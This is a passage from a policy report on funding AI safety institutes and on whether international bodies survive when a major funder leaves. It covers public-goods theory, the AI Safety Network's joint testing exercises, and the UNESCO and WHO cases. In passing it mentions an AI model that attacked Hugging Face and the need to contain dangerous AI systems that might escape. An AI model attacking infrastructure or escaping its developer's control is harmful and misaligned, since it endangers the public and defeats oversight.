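Britain provides nine-tenths of the roughly $98 million a year that AISI and CAISI have together, so its own decisions are the main risk to that funding. If Britain stopped and Congress gave CAISI the $28 million requested for fiscal 2027, the two-country total would fall by 71 per cent. If Congress instead gave CAISI the $100 million that Obernolte thinks it will eventually need, American money would replace all of the British money. The effect of a British withdrawal therefore depends on how much the United States would want to spend, which is hard to infer from CAISI's current budget.

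Money is also a poor measure of replacement. The model treats a dollar spent in Washington as equal to a dollar spent in London, but a new American team would need time to learn what AISI's staff already know, and it might publish less.

More British spending could lead other governments to spend less. The extra £120 million that AISI received in October 2026 gives them a reason to, particularly if they mainly want someone to test the models. Free riding is one possible explanation if Canada or Australia now lets its institute shrink. Governments that keep spending probably do so because their own institutes bring them benefits that other countries don't share.

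### Why this doesn't say how long funding will last

A's decision to stop paying in the worked example is an assumption, not a result of the model. As long as incomes, tastes and costs stay the same, A gains from paying 30 and will keep paying it every year, even though B and C pay nothing. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that a large ally can't easily threaten to leave, because it would give up something it values more than the others do. Unfair shares alone are therefore not a reason to expect a state to leave.

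The model identifies the changes that would make A pay less: a fall in its income, a rise in the cost of the good, or a loss of interest in the benefits. It doesn't predict when they will happen, though. It also assumes that a government is like one person with steady preferences, but an election can replace the people who thought an institute was worth having.

*Brothers in Arms* (2010), a laboratory experiment on alliances, found much less free riding than theory predicts while players faced an outside enemy, but this solidarity could quickly disappear once the enemy was gone. If alarm over the attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents of 2026 persuaded governments to pay more than their narrow interest required, they could cut back after a quiet year or two. Governments may change course more slowly than laboratory players, though, because they have budgets to defend and staff they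 would have to dismiss.

How NATO's members divided costs revealed little about how long the alliance would last. A country's size was a fairly good predictor of which members spent the most in 1964 but was almost useless by 1996, yet the alliance survived the whole period with the United States as its largest funder.

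## Do evaluation, standards and research need different funders?

Evaluation, standards and research need different numbers of funders, and only some of the work needs much public money. One committed government can pay for a safety method or testing tool that everyone then uses. Tests that cover many models and languages need several governments, at least one of which must be able to run them. Standards committees can operate with little public money because companies supply much of the labour. Extra money helps least with containing dangerous AI systems, because one careless participant can undo everyone else's precautions.

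The basic contribution model misses these differences because it adds all contributions together, so a pound is equally useful whoever spends it.

### Sums, best efforts and weakest links

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the supply of a public good can equal the sum of what people provide, the largest single contribution, or the smallest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, uses the example of a walled city. The wall's strength may depend on all the builders' combined work. If the wall varies in height, whether attackers get in depends on the lowest stretch. If the city has several walls, it depends on the highest one.

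*Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) applies the same distinction to cooperation between states. One capable country could deflect an asteroid for everyone, but eradicating polio requires every country to eliminate it. Slowing climate change depends on the total cut in emissions.

Suppose countries A, B and C contribute 60, 30 and 10, and B and C change nothing when A stops paying.

| Type of good | Supply, *G* | While A pays | After A stops |
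|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | *g*A + *g*B + *g*C | 100 | 40 |
| Best-effort | max(*g*A, *g*B, *g*C) | 60 | 30 |
| Weakest-link | min(*g*A, *g*B, *g*C) | 10 | 0, or 10 if A no longer affects the result |

If A stops vaccinating against polio but people still travel from there, the disease can spread, and the supply of protection falls to zero. The supply stays at 10 only if nothing that happens in A can affect B or C.

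B and C would probably not keep their spending unchanged, though. While A pays for a best-effort good, their 40 adds nothing, so they have reason to spend nothing. In Varian's model, only one party contributes. If A then leaves, the supply drops to zero until B has built something from scratch. Anomaly (2009), a review of *Why Cooperate?*, notes that leaders may also hold back because they hope another capable country will pay.

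Free riding makes less sense with a weakest-link good, because a country that cuts its contribution below the others' lowers the supply for itself too. Hirshleifer thought this helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on each person doing their duty. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed in laboratory experiments that free riding was lowest with weakest-link goods and highest with best-effort ones.

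No country gains by doing more than the least careful one. In Varian's model, the parties can get stuck at any shared level of precaution between zero and what the least keen party wants. If they act in turn and can see what the others have done, they settle at the top of that range. Letting countries check each other's precautions may therefore achieve more than a larger budget.

A rich country can also pay to strengthen a weaker one. If A gave 20 of its 60 to C, the contributions would be 40, 30 and 30, and the supply would triple without new money. The supply would fall back to 10 or less if A stopped the aid.

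### Research and shared software

A published safety method is a best-effort good, since a developer needs only the best one available. But no funder knows in advance which team will find it. Suppose ten teams each have an independent 10 per cent chance of solving a problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65 per cent. If a funder that pays for six of the teams leaves, that chance falls to 34 per cent, so losing 60 per cent of the teams cuts the chance of success by just under half.

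The calculation doesn't hold if all the teams are trying the same idea, because they would probably fail together. Thurnherr warns that institutes which share too much, or avoid all duplication, could create a research "monoculture". Research can survive on one funder, but several funders with different hunches are more likely to back the idea that works.

AISI's testing software, Inspect, fits the best-effort class fairly well, since an institute elsewhere can use it without building its own. But Singapore's institute uses a different open-source testing tool, Moonshot, which would be hard to explain if only the best tool mattered. Inspect also resembles a summed good, because every test someone writes for it adds to what its users can measure. If AISI closed, somebody else would have to keep updating the code as models changed.

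### What the Network's joint tests depended on

Testing many models in many languages looks like a summed good, because each test adds to what people know. The Network has published three joint exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot in November 2024. Singapore led the second, on safeguards in ten languages, published in February 2025, although *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) also lists Japan and Britain as leaders. The third, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those for cyber-attacks.

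The second exercise started from 699 English prompts, many written to get a model to reveal private data or help with a crime. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated these into nine other languages, producing over 6,000 new prompts. Singapore gave the prompts to two open-weight models and used a third to judge the answers. Speakers of each language at the member institutes then checked those judgments.

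If Kenya had dropped out, the exercise would have lost little besides its Kiswahili results, as the summed model predicts. Losing Singapore would have been far worse, because it ran the tests in all ten languages and wrote the guide that the human checkers followed. Japan and Australia also ran tests, but only in Japanese and Mandarin Chinese. Language coverage was therefore a summed good, but the testing and guidance behind it depended on one institute's effort.

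The same was true of the third exercise. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 79 fraud tasks. Kenya wrote ten of them, but Singapore ran them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compares every member's role in all three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, and the published record doesn't show Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them. The documents don't show whether the two countries chose this. Either way, not all of the Network's ten members have shown they could keep such tests going.

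The joint testing exercises have already continued without one of their early leaders. The United States helped to lead the pilot but took no part in the third exercise, which was the largest so far according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The reports name 46 contributors to the second exercise and 70 to the third. However, the second exercise and the British-led half of the third used only open models, so members didn't need early access to closed models, which the United States is best placed to provide. Adan and colleagues also found no further published exercise by November 2026, more than a year after the third. Smaller groups can still work together. For example, Singapore AISI has published a joint evaluation with South Korea's institute on whether agents leak data.

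Tests differ in quality, though, so adding them up can mislead. In the third exercise, the two AI judges disagreed with human checkers about 23 and 28 per cent of the time, and Adan and colleagues note that automated judging was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A hundred poor tests may miss a flaw that one skilled team would find. Testing for the worst flaw in a new model is therefore closer to a best-effort good. If AISI closed and ten small institutes shared its budget, they would probably find less.

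Testing can also have a weakest link, because someone seeking harmful help can choose the language in which a model's safeguards are poorest. In the second exercise, results in other languages were within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results, so safeguards were weaker in some languages, but not dramatically.

### Containment and incident reports

Containment means keeping a dangerous AI system, or the files needed to run it, under its developer's control. As with polio eradication, an escape or theft anywhere could affect everyone, but the developer that loses control need not be poor. The model that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a rich American company, and foreign aid would not have prevented the attack.

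Only a few companies have the most advanced models, so for now few places have to be secure. As more developers catch up, containment becomes harder, because a larger group is more likely to include a careless member. Similarly, in Varian's model, adding participants makes a weakest-link system, which depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, less reliable when their costs differ. But it makes a system that depends on total effort more reliable.

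Incident reporting falls between the two classes. Other countries learn something from each report, so the benefits add up, but a country that hides a serious incident can leave everyone exposed to the same fault. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a correction to his earlier paper, gives a formula for such cases that puts more weight on smaller contributions. With invented weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, from smallest contribution to largest, contributions of 10, 30 and 60 produce a supply of 40. If A, which contributes 60, stops but is still counted as contributing zero, the supply falls to 12.5, a drop of 69 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for a simple sum.

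Rules may improve incident reporting more than grants would. Anomaly cites Barrett's comparison of two environmental treaties. Once enough countries had joined the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, it imposed trade sanctions on those that stayed out or broke the rules. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change set limits for only 38 rich countries. Governments could similarly make incident reports a condition of selling an AI model in their markets. But Anomaly adds that the ozone treaty was also easier to obey, because the banned chemicals had cheap substitutes. Strict containment has no obvious cheap substitute, since it can mean delaying a product or not releasing it.

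Anomaly also criticises Barrett for counting bans on therapeutic cloning as a global public good when many people don't want such bans. The same problem arises with open-weight AI models. A government that fears misuse may see their release as a failure of containment, while one that can't afford American models may see it as a benefit, and funding won't settle that disagreement.

### Why companies do much of the work on standards

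Countries have a reason to work together on standards that evaluation and research mostly lack, because each country gains by using what the others use. Barrett's fourth example, international time, works this way. According to lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) on a later Barrett paper, states struggle to cooperate voluntarily but coordinate relatively easily.

Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt. An institute that gives it one attempt will report a success rate of about 20 per cent. One that gives it ten attempts and counts the task as completed if any of them succeeds will report 89 per cent, if the attempts are independent. Both are right, but a minister who compares their results might think they had tested different models. Once the institutes agree on a number of attempts, none gains much by changing it on its own.

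The Network completed its first guidance on such questions around its 2026 meeting in Seoul. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose tests, set up models and score answers so that results are comparable. It builds on a NIST document, which other countries could keep using even if the United States left the Network.

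People can agree that a common standard would be useful and still disagree about which one to adopt, and companies have a strong interest in that choice. A company whose products already meet the standard saves the cost of changing them, and its staff learn the requirements before competitors do. Companies therefore lend experts to the formal standards committees. As an invented example, if 100 experts who each cost their employer £100,000 a year gave a fifth of their time, the employers would be contributing £2 million a year. Contributions like this could let a committee do a great deal of work with a small public budget.

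The drawback is that companies have reason to resist a test their own products would fail. Charities, small firms and poorer countries often have nobody to send, so a modest amount of public money could make a committee much more balanced. Without that money, committees would probably still produce standards, but weaker ones. Committees also can't count on companies to keep providing labour. If the EU weakened its AI Act, for example, companies would have less reason to help write the standards that support it.

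Araujo and colleagues report criticism that safety institutes may duplicate the work of standards bodies. The overlap is useful when an institute brings test results that a standards committee couldn't produce itself. Even when a standard specifies how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, somebody has to run the test.

### Which work could survive on one funder

| Work | Closest type of good | Who has to keep supporting it | Likely effect if Britain stopped paying |
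|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Best-effort | One funder, though several can try more ideas | Published methods remain, but fewer teams look for new ones |
| Inspect | Best-effort, with summed additions | One organisation to maintain it | The code remains but becomes outdated unless someone takes over |
| Finding dangerous flaws in new models | Best-effort | One skilled institute with access to the models | A severe loss, because few institutes could take over |
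| Tests across models and languages | Summed | Several governments, including one that can run the tests | Most languages remain, but cyber tests need a new leader |
| Incident reporting | Between summed and weakest-link | Every country with a major developer | Reports from Britain could dry up |
| Containment | Weakest-link | Every developer, and governments that check them | Little direct effect if British developers stay careful |
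| Standards | Coordination | Companies, with some public money for other participants | Committees continue with less independent evidence |

If one funder supports the work alone, that funder can also end it. States may therefore want duplicates that they control, even though the smaller effort counts as waste under the best-effort formula.

Suppose two countries can either put 60 into one laboratory or put 30 into each of two, and every laboratory has a 20 per cent chance of closing. If only the best surviving laboratory counts towards supply, the single laboratory provides 48 on average and the pair about 29. But the chance of having no laboratory left is 20 per cent with one and 4 per cent with two, if closures are independent. Splitting the money makes sense only if having no laboratory would be especially harmful, or if a laboratory half the size is more than half as good.

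Both conditions are plausible in AI testing. Models could become much more capable while a replacement team was still learning the work. A second laboratory can also catch the first one's mistakes. After Britain's access to American models came into doubt in September 2026, another government may consider a smaller laboratory of its own a sensible expense, provided it can get access to the models.

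## How often do states leave international bodies, and how long do such bodies last?

States rarely leave treaty-based international organisations, and most of these organisations survive when a member does leave. About one in twelve ends within ten years of being founded. But these findings are only a rough guide to shared AI safety institutions, because hardly any of those institutions are based on a treaty and the main studies exclude informal bodies.

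### How often states leave

In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organisations. They included only organisations with a treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings, and they counted suspensions separately. They found most cases through news reports, so they may have missed some withdrawals from obscure bodies.

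*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), by the same researchers, covers 532 organisations. In an average year, members announced withdrawals from 1.4 per cent of them. The rate per membership is far lower. The paper counts 334 announcements over the organisations' combined lifetime of roughly 18,000 years, so if the average organisation had 20 members, states announced withdrawal from about one membership in 1,100 each year.

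States threaten to leave international organisations much more often than they actually leave. By some calculations, they carry out only about 10 per cent of these threats. Most organisations impose a waiting period of six months to a year, during which a government can change its mind. About half of the states that leave eventually come back, although the share is 40 per cent in the 2024 paper.

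A state that leaves can take a long time to return. The United States announced in 1983 that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and rejoined in 2003. A large organisation with other sources of income can survive that long without one member, but a laboratory that lost its main funder would have to lay off staff within months.

### Which governments leave, and whether others follow

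Governments are more likely to leave when their preferences have moved away from those of the other members, and when their power is declining. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas explain both patterns in terms of bargaining. A government whose preferences differ from the other members' has more to complain about and is less likely to get its way by staying. A declining state has reason to use its leverage before losing more of it, while a rising state can wait.

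The bargaining explanation differs from hegemonic stability theory, in which a declining leader stops paying because it gains less from the arrangement. If the bargaining explanation is right, a large funder that threatens to leave may want better terms and may stay if it gets them.

Domestic politics affects withdrawals less than recent headlines suggest. In their first statistical study, of about 200 withdrawals since 1945, the two researchers found no general link with nationalism, though the level of democracy in the country and in the organisation made some difference. Nationalist governments are common and withdrawals are rare, so most nationalist governments stay. States sometimes leave just to save money, as Canada did when it left several organisations after an austerity budget in the early 2010s.

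Most departures don't set off others, but the exit of a powerful state makes further exits more likely. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more states left within five years. Under the basic burden-sharing model, the remaining states would instead replace part of the lost funding, and Denmark and Switzerland did offer extra money when the United States left the same organisation in the 1990s. The eight states that left after Britain may also have shared its complaints, in which case they might have left anyway.

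### The American departures of 2025 and 2026

In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies. At the historical rate, all governments combined would take about 19 years to make that many withdrawals.

However, only a handful of the 66 bodies on the list are formal organisations of the kind that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count. The United States belongs to about 90 such organisations. Roughly half of the 66 are part of the UN system, and most of the others are forums, coalitions, funds and programmes that lack a secretariat, state members or regular full meetings.

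Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas consider the plan limited in scale for formal organisations, since the United States is staying in the UN itself and the World Bank, where it has most influence. The list is more worrying for loosely organised bodies, which make up much of it. But we can't calculate a rate of withdrawal from such bodies using the list alone, because we would also need to know how many the United States had joined.

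The two researchers also find that withdrawals have not become more common over time, though their count stops in 2022.

### How long organisations last

Estimates of the share of international organisations that have ended range from a fifth to two-fifths, mainly because researchers define an ending differently. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) counts mergers and handovers to a successor as endings, while *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) separates them from outright deaths.

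| Study | Organisations | Period | Ended in any way | Ended without a successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 561 | 1815–2015 | 218 (39%) | At least 110 (20%) |
| Debre and Dijkstra | Sample of 150 | 1815–2014 | 61 (41%) | 36 (24%) |
| Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas | 532 | 1909–2014 | – | 136 (26%) |

New organisations are at the greatest risk. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's dataset covers 561 organisations, all founded by 2005, so each had at least ten years in which to fail. Of these, 47 (8 per cent) ended in their first decade. About 20 per cent ended within 20 years, a slight underestimate because the youngest had not yet reached that age.

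Debre and Dijkstra estimated that half of all international organisations last at least 65 years, using a method that accounts for those still operating. The organisations that ended had lasted 23 years on average, but that figure understates the typical lifespan because it leaves out the survivors.

The risk of an organisation ending also varies greatly between periods. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that 29 per cent of existing organisations ended in the 1940s, 5 per cent in the 1980s and 18 per cent in the 1990s. A forecast for the 1990s based on the 1980s rate would have predicted fewer than a third of the endings that occurred. Her later article, *What Kills International Organizations?* (2021), identifies outside shocks as a leading cause.

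### What predicts survival

All three studies use a Cox model, which estimates how a feature of an organisation changes its risk of ending at any given time. The model gives each feature a coefficient, *b*, and the feature multiplies the risk by *e*^*b*. A coefficient of 0 means no effect, and 0.69 means the risk doubles. The table covers endings without a successor.

| Feature | Study | Coefficient | Estimated effect on risk |
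|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 staff | Debre and Dijkstra | −2.22 | 89% lower |
| Ten more members | Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | −0.45 | 36% lower |
| Technical or scientific purpose, compared with economic | Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | −0.75 | 53% lower |
| Security purpose, compared with economic | Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 0.58 | 79% higher |
| Distribution of power among members | Debre and Dijkstra | 0.11 | No clear effect |
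| Growth of members' economies | Debre and Dijkstra | 0.36 | No clear effect |
| Any member announced its exit the year before | Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas | 0.46 | No clear effect |
| A founding member did so | Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas | 1.66 | About five times as high |
| An economically powerful member did so | Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas | −36.99 | Too extreme to interpret as a size |

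The results by purpose are encouraging for bodies that compare measurements. Several technical organisations from the nineteenth century still exist, including the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, founded in 1875. Governments need their work and seldom quarrel over it. But the British and American AI institutes increasingly describe their work in terms of national security, and security organisations have the worst record.

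Some small organisations also failed despite having a technical purpose. The International Secretariat for the Unification of Pharmacological Terms, founded in 1902 to standardise the names of drugs, had only nine members when the First World War began. The war cut its funding and made travel difficult, and its work soon stopped. The World Health Organization took over its intended role after 1948.

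### Whether losing a dominant state is fatal

The studies offer little support for the idea, implied by hegemonic stability theory, that an organisation is in danger when its strongest member declines or leaves. Debre and Dijkstra found no clear link between how power is distributed among an organisation's members and whether the organisation survives. They measured power using six indicators, including military spending, energy use and population.

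The 1990s also fit the theory poorly. American dominance increased after the Soviet collapse, yet more organisations ended in every region. A defender of the theory could reply that the Soviet Union had dominated its own bloc, and that the Warsaw Pact and Comecon, the bloc's economic organisation, ended when Soviet power weakened.

The coefficient for departures by powerful states, −36.99, is hard to interpret. Models usually produce such numbers when an event never happens in one group, so probably no organisation in the data ended in the year after a powerful member announced its exit. Taken literally, the coefficient would mean that losing a rich member almost eliminates an organisation's risk of ending, which would be even stronger evidence against the theory.

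Over longer periods, 51 organisations lost a powerful member, and five of them ceased to exist. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that such an exit can prompt reforms or unite the remaining states, but they don't claim it would help every organisation. Their broad definition of "powerful" includes any state with one of the organisation's three largest economies, so a small regional body could have three powerful members and no hegemon.

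The American record is closer to a test of the theory. The United States withdrew from 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011, and none of them died. If each had faced the average one-in-four chance of dying, the chance of all 12 surviving would have been only about 3 per cent. But the United States tends to belong to large, well-established organisations, such as UNESCO and Interpol, which were less likely to die anyway.

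The departure of a founding member is a worse sign. The organisation's risk of dying in a given year is then about five times as high, at nearly 4 per cent instead of roughly 0.7 per cent, though that still leaves a 96 per cent chance of surviving the next year. A founder may also leave because the organisation is already failing. Founders left the Warsaw Pact before it dissolved, for example, and the end of the Cold War explains both their departure and the dissolution.

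Neither result is very robust. Both lose statistical significance if the researchers date a withdrawal from when it takes effect rather than when the state announces it.

The finding that an average withdrawal does no harm is uncertain too. Members had withdrawn from only about 7 per cent of the organisations that died, so the model has few cases. Within its margin of error, the risk of death after a withdrawal could be anywhere from 60 per cent lower to six times higher. An earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, argued that the danger grows when a larger share of members leaves. The published version finds no clear evidence of such an effect.

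### Whether size and staff protect an organisation

Burden-sharing theory predicts that states contribute less as their incomes fall. Debre and Dijkstra found no clear link between members' economic growth and an organisation's death, but the theory may still be right about contributions, since an organisation can survive on a smaller budget.

Economists also expect small groups to cooperate more easily, while Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that large organisations last longer. Both can be true, because a large membership may make it harder to agree on a budget but also provides more combinations of members that could keep the organisation going if one state left.

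The direction of causation is unclear, though. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used each organisation's last recorded membership, and states tend to join successful organisations and leave failing ones. Debre and Dijkstra used yearly membership figures and found no clear effect.

Staff numbers have the largest effect in the table. Staff probably do help an organisation survive, because they can find compromises between governments, look for new donors and take on new tasks when old ones disappear. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) also reports that 21 major organisations have died since 1815, a much lower rate than among minor ones.

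But the 89 per cent figure is probably too high, for three reasons:

- **Governments hire more staff for organisations they value.** They would be more likely to keep those organisations anyway, as Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge.
- **Records for dead organisations are poor.** Exact staff numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the gaps concerned ones that had ended. If sources described an organisation but gave no sign of a sizeable staff, Debre and Dijkstra classed it as small.
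- **The sample was not fully random.** Debre and Dijkstra made sure that it included prominent organisations such as the UN, NATO and the International Monetary Fund, which have large staffs and still exist.

In the sample, only four organisations with more than 50 staff closed. The League of Nations closed because of war, Comecon because the Cold War ended, and the Rhineland Commission because Germany rearmed. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, worked on computing and closed because its field was changing quickly and UNESCO had become a competitor. One case is weak evidence, but AI institutions also work in a fast-changing field with several overlapping bodies.

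### Organisations that exist but do little

An international organisation can survive without being useful. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), the political scientist Julia Gray found that only about half of the international economic organisations she examined were functioning. The rest were either dead or what she called zombies, which exist in name but do very little. She found that organisations stayed more active when they had capable staff who could carry out policy independently.

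Under the usual definition, an organisation counts as dead through inactivity only after ten years without a full meeting, so much of this inactivity is not counted. If the Network stopped meeting at the end of 2026, it could count as alive until 2036. The rule can also count an organisation as dead too soon. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni notes that the Arab Maghreb Union stopped meeting in 1994 and started again in 2012.

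Gray found that only half of economic organisations were functioning. For AI testing, that may be a better guide to the risk than the quarter of organisations that died in the other studies, because a network could stop publishing tests without losing any members.

### Why informal bodies may not last as long

Very few AI bodies would qualify for these datasets, because most are informal or belong to a single country. China's WAICO comes closest because it has a founding agreement and a headquarters.

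Researchers exclude informal bodies partly because it is hard to say when one has ended. Governments can dissolve a treaty organisation on a known date, but an informal arrangement may stop influencing what they do without formally ending. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni points out that the main theories of why institutions last all expect formal organisations to last longer, because they are harder to create, which makes governments more reluctant to start again, and because they have officials who will defend them.

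Leaving an informal body also has milder consequences. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) argues that withdrawal damages a state's reputation because other countries see it as breaking a commitment. The Network's members have made few commitments to each other that leaving would break.

Informality could help a body last if it let members adapt quickly. Debre and Dijkstra tested a related idea, that organizations survive longer when their treaties allow withdrawal, amendments and loosely defined tasks. None of these kinds of flexibility clearly improved survival, which led them to question how durable informal and networked arrangements would be. However, they studied only bodies with treaties, so the result may not apply to bodies without one.

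The studies also exclude bodies created by existing organisations, such as the UN's scientific panel on AI. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni cites research that found that, between 1981 and 1992, such bodies ended significantly more often than organisations founded directly by states. Governments join them automatically through the parent organisation, which can usually close them without a new treaty.

AISI and CAISI are most comparable to other government agencies. Debre and Dijkstra cite a 2002 study by Lewis, who found that agencies are more likely to close when their opponents gain power. Both institutes have survived a change of government, but neither case is a good test of Lewis's finding, because neither incoming government was set on closing its institute.

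## What happened to other bodies when their largest funder stopped paying?

UNESCO, the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's climate science panel and the ITER fusion project all survived losing the United States as a leading funder. Other governments seldom replaced all the money. Within about a year, UNESCO (after 2011) and the WHO (after 2025) had each replaced roughly half of what they lost, and they cut staff and programmes to cover the rest. The climate panel replaced all the lost money after 2017, when the gap was only a few million dollars a year, but has not done so since 2025.

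### Why these four bodies

UNESCO, the WHO, the climate panel and ITER were each funded by several governments, a leading funder of each stopped paying, and what happened next is documented. Their work also resembles different parts of AI safety work. UNESCO and the WHO set standards and run programmes, the climate panel reviews science for governments, and ITER is a single expensive research project.

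All four still exist, so they can't show how often such bodies survive. An organisation that closes soon after losing its main funder leaves few records and attracts few researchers. Suppose ten bodies lost a funder, four of them closed, and the other six replaced half of the money on average. Anyone studying only the survivors would conclude that 50 per cent replacement was normal, but the average for all ten would be 30 per cent. Cases like the small pharmacology secretariat that stopped work when the First World War cut its funding are easy to miss.

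These cases are also limited because the United States was the departing funder in each one. It is rich enough to come back whenever it likes, and other governments may have political reasons to step in when it leaves. They might react differently if Britain or Japan stopped paying.

### UNESCO

The United States gave UNESCO notice in December 1983 and left at the end of 1984. It had been paying a quarter of the agency's mandatory dues. Britain, which had paid about a twentieth, left a year later. The remaining members mostly cut the budget instead of paying more. The United States did not rejoin until 2003.

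UNESCO got no notice before it lost its US funding in 2011. Its members admitted Palestine on 31 October, and American laws from the 1990s then required the US government to stop paying. UNESCO (2011) said that this left it $65 million short for that year, with only two months remaining. It would also lose 22 per cent of its $653 million budget for 2012–13, or about $144 million.

Almost all of the money UNESCO lost was dues. The United States gave less than $1 million of the roughly $200 million UNESCO received each year in voluntary contributions, according to Global Issues' *Q&A* (2012).

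UNESCO set up an emergency fund and had pledges of about $70 million within a year. Erlanger (2012) reported that Saudi Arabia had promised $20 million and Norway $20 million over two years. The pledges equalled 49 per cent of the money missing from the 2012–13 budget, but only a third of the total loss including the $65 million for 2011. Some of the pledged money had yet to arrive.

UNESCO covered much of the rest of the shortfall with cuts. Within days, it paused some activities to revise their costs, according to UN News' *UNESCO sets up fund to cover budget shortfall* (2011). Skift reported that it later cancelled projects and left 336 jobs unfilled, about 15 per cent of its workforce.

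The gifts did not lead to higher dues. For 2014–15 the members again approved a budget of $653 million but planned to spend only $507 million, 22 per cent less, which is the same share as the missing American dues. Three years after the halt, the other members had therefore replaced almost none of the lost dues, although gifts still paid for individual projects.

UNESCO's finances eventually recovered, mainly through voluntary contributions. In July 2025 its director-general, Audrey Azoulay, said that these contributions had doubled since 2018 and that the United States now provided only 8 per cent of the total budget. Because the new money was voluntary, UNESCO had less secure funding and less control over how it was spent.

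The United States formally left UNESCO at the end of 2018, seven years after it stopped paying, so the exit cost UNESCO little. It rejoined in July 2023, after Congress allowed an exception to the 1990s laws, partly because American officials worried that China was gaining influence in their absence. Two years later the Trump administration announced another exit, the third by NE Global's count (*U.S. plans to exit dozens of international organizations*, 2026). It takes effect on 31 December 2026, about 17 months after the announcement.

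### The World Health Organization

President Trump gave the WHO one year's notice of US withdrawal on 20 January 2025, but much of the money stopped at once. Several agreements for voluntary contributions ended, and the WHO lost $259 million it had not yet spent, according to WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025). The WHO also stopped counting on American dues, which lowered its expected dues income for 2024–25 from $1,148 million to $887 million.

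When the United States joined the World Health Organization in 1948, it reserved the right to leave if it gave a year's notice and met its financial obligations for the current year. When the notice expired in January 2026, it still owed about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset* (2026).

The two losses add up to about $520 million. The WHO had expected $751 million from the United States for 2024–25, with $261 million in dues and $490 million in voluntary contributions, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States to Discuss US Withdrawal from WHO*. Some of the voluntary money had presumably been spent before the notice. The United States contributed $1,284 million in 2022–23, but the Covid-19 pandemic makes those years a poor baseline.

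Losing dues and losing gifts caused different problems. The gifts had supported particular programmes, and the United States had paid for about half of the WHO's work on tuberculosis and 75 per cent of its work on HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases, according to Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization*. Dues can pay for anything, including staff whom no donor wants to sponsor. In March 2025 the WHO had 96 per cent of the money for its base budget, counting expected gifts. But so much of that money was earmarked that the WHO was $317 million short for that year's salaries, even after planning savings of $148 million, nearly half of them from travel.

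The WHO's remaining members did not divide the American dues among themselves. The WHO's *Assessed contributions* (2025) set out a "78% model", a smaller budget planned without the American 22 per cent. Members did, however, raise everyone's dues by 20 per cent in May 2025. The WHO's draft figures imply that this would bring in about $90 million more a year from members other than the United States, or 71 per cent of the roughly $126 million that the United States was supposed to pay in 2025.

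WHO members had been working towards higher dues since before Trump returned to office, so the increase was at most partly a response to the US exit. But they could have dropped it when the largest payer left, and they did not. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the agency would have been in a far worse position without the increase, UN News (2026) reported. Income from dues is $537 million a year, instead of the $689 million it would have been if the United States had stayed and paid the higher rate too.

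The WHO also received $170 million in new pledges for 2026–27 at the same meeting in May 2025, according to Health Policy Watch's *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget*. Together with the extra revenue from two years of higher dues, that comes to about $350 million, or 46 per cent of the $751 million that the WHO had expected from the United States for the previous two years. The net figure is probably lower, because Germany and Britain were reducing their support for global health and Argentina was also leaving the WHO.

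China's part in this is hard to establish. It promised $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year, but Health Policy Watch reported new commitments of only $50 million a year. The difference may be China's higher dues, which the WHO's draft raises by $50 million a year because China's share under the UN formula goes up from 15 to 20 per cent and all members' dues are rising. 林 (2026), in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*, a Chinese-language round-up of foreign coverage, reported no record of payment after 17 months. If half of the promise consists of dues, people looking for a donation wouldn't find that half.

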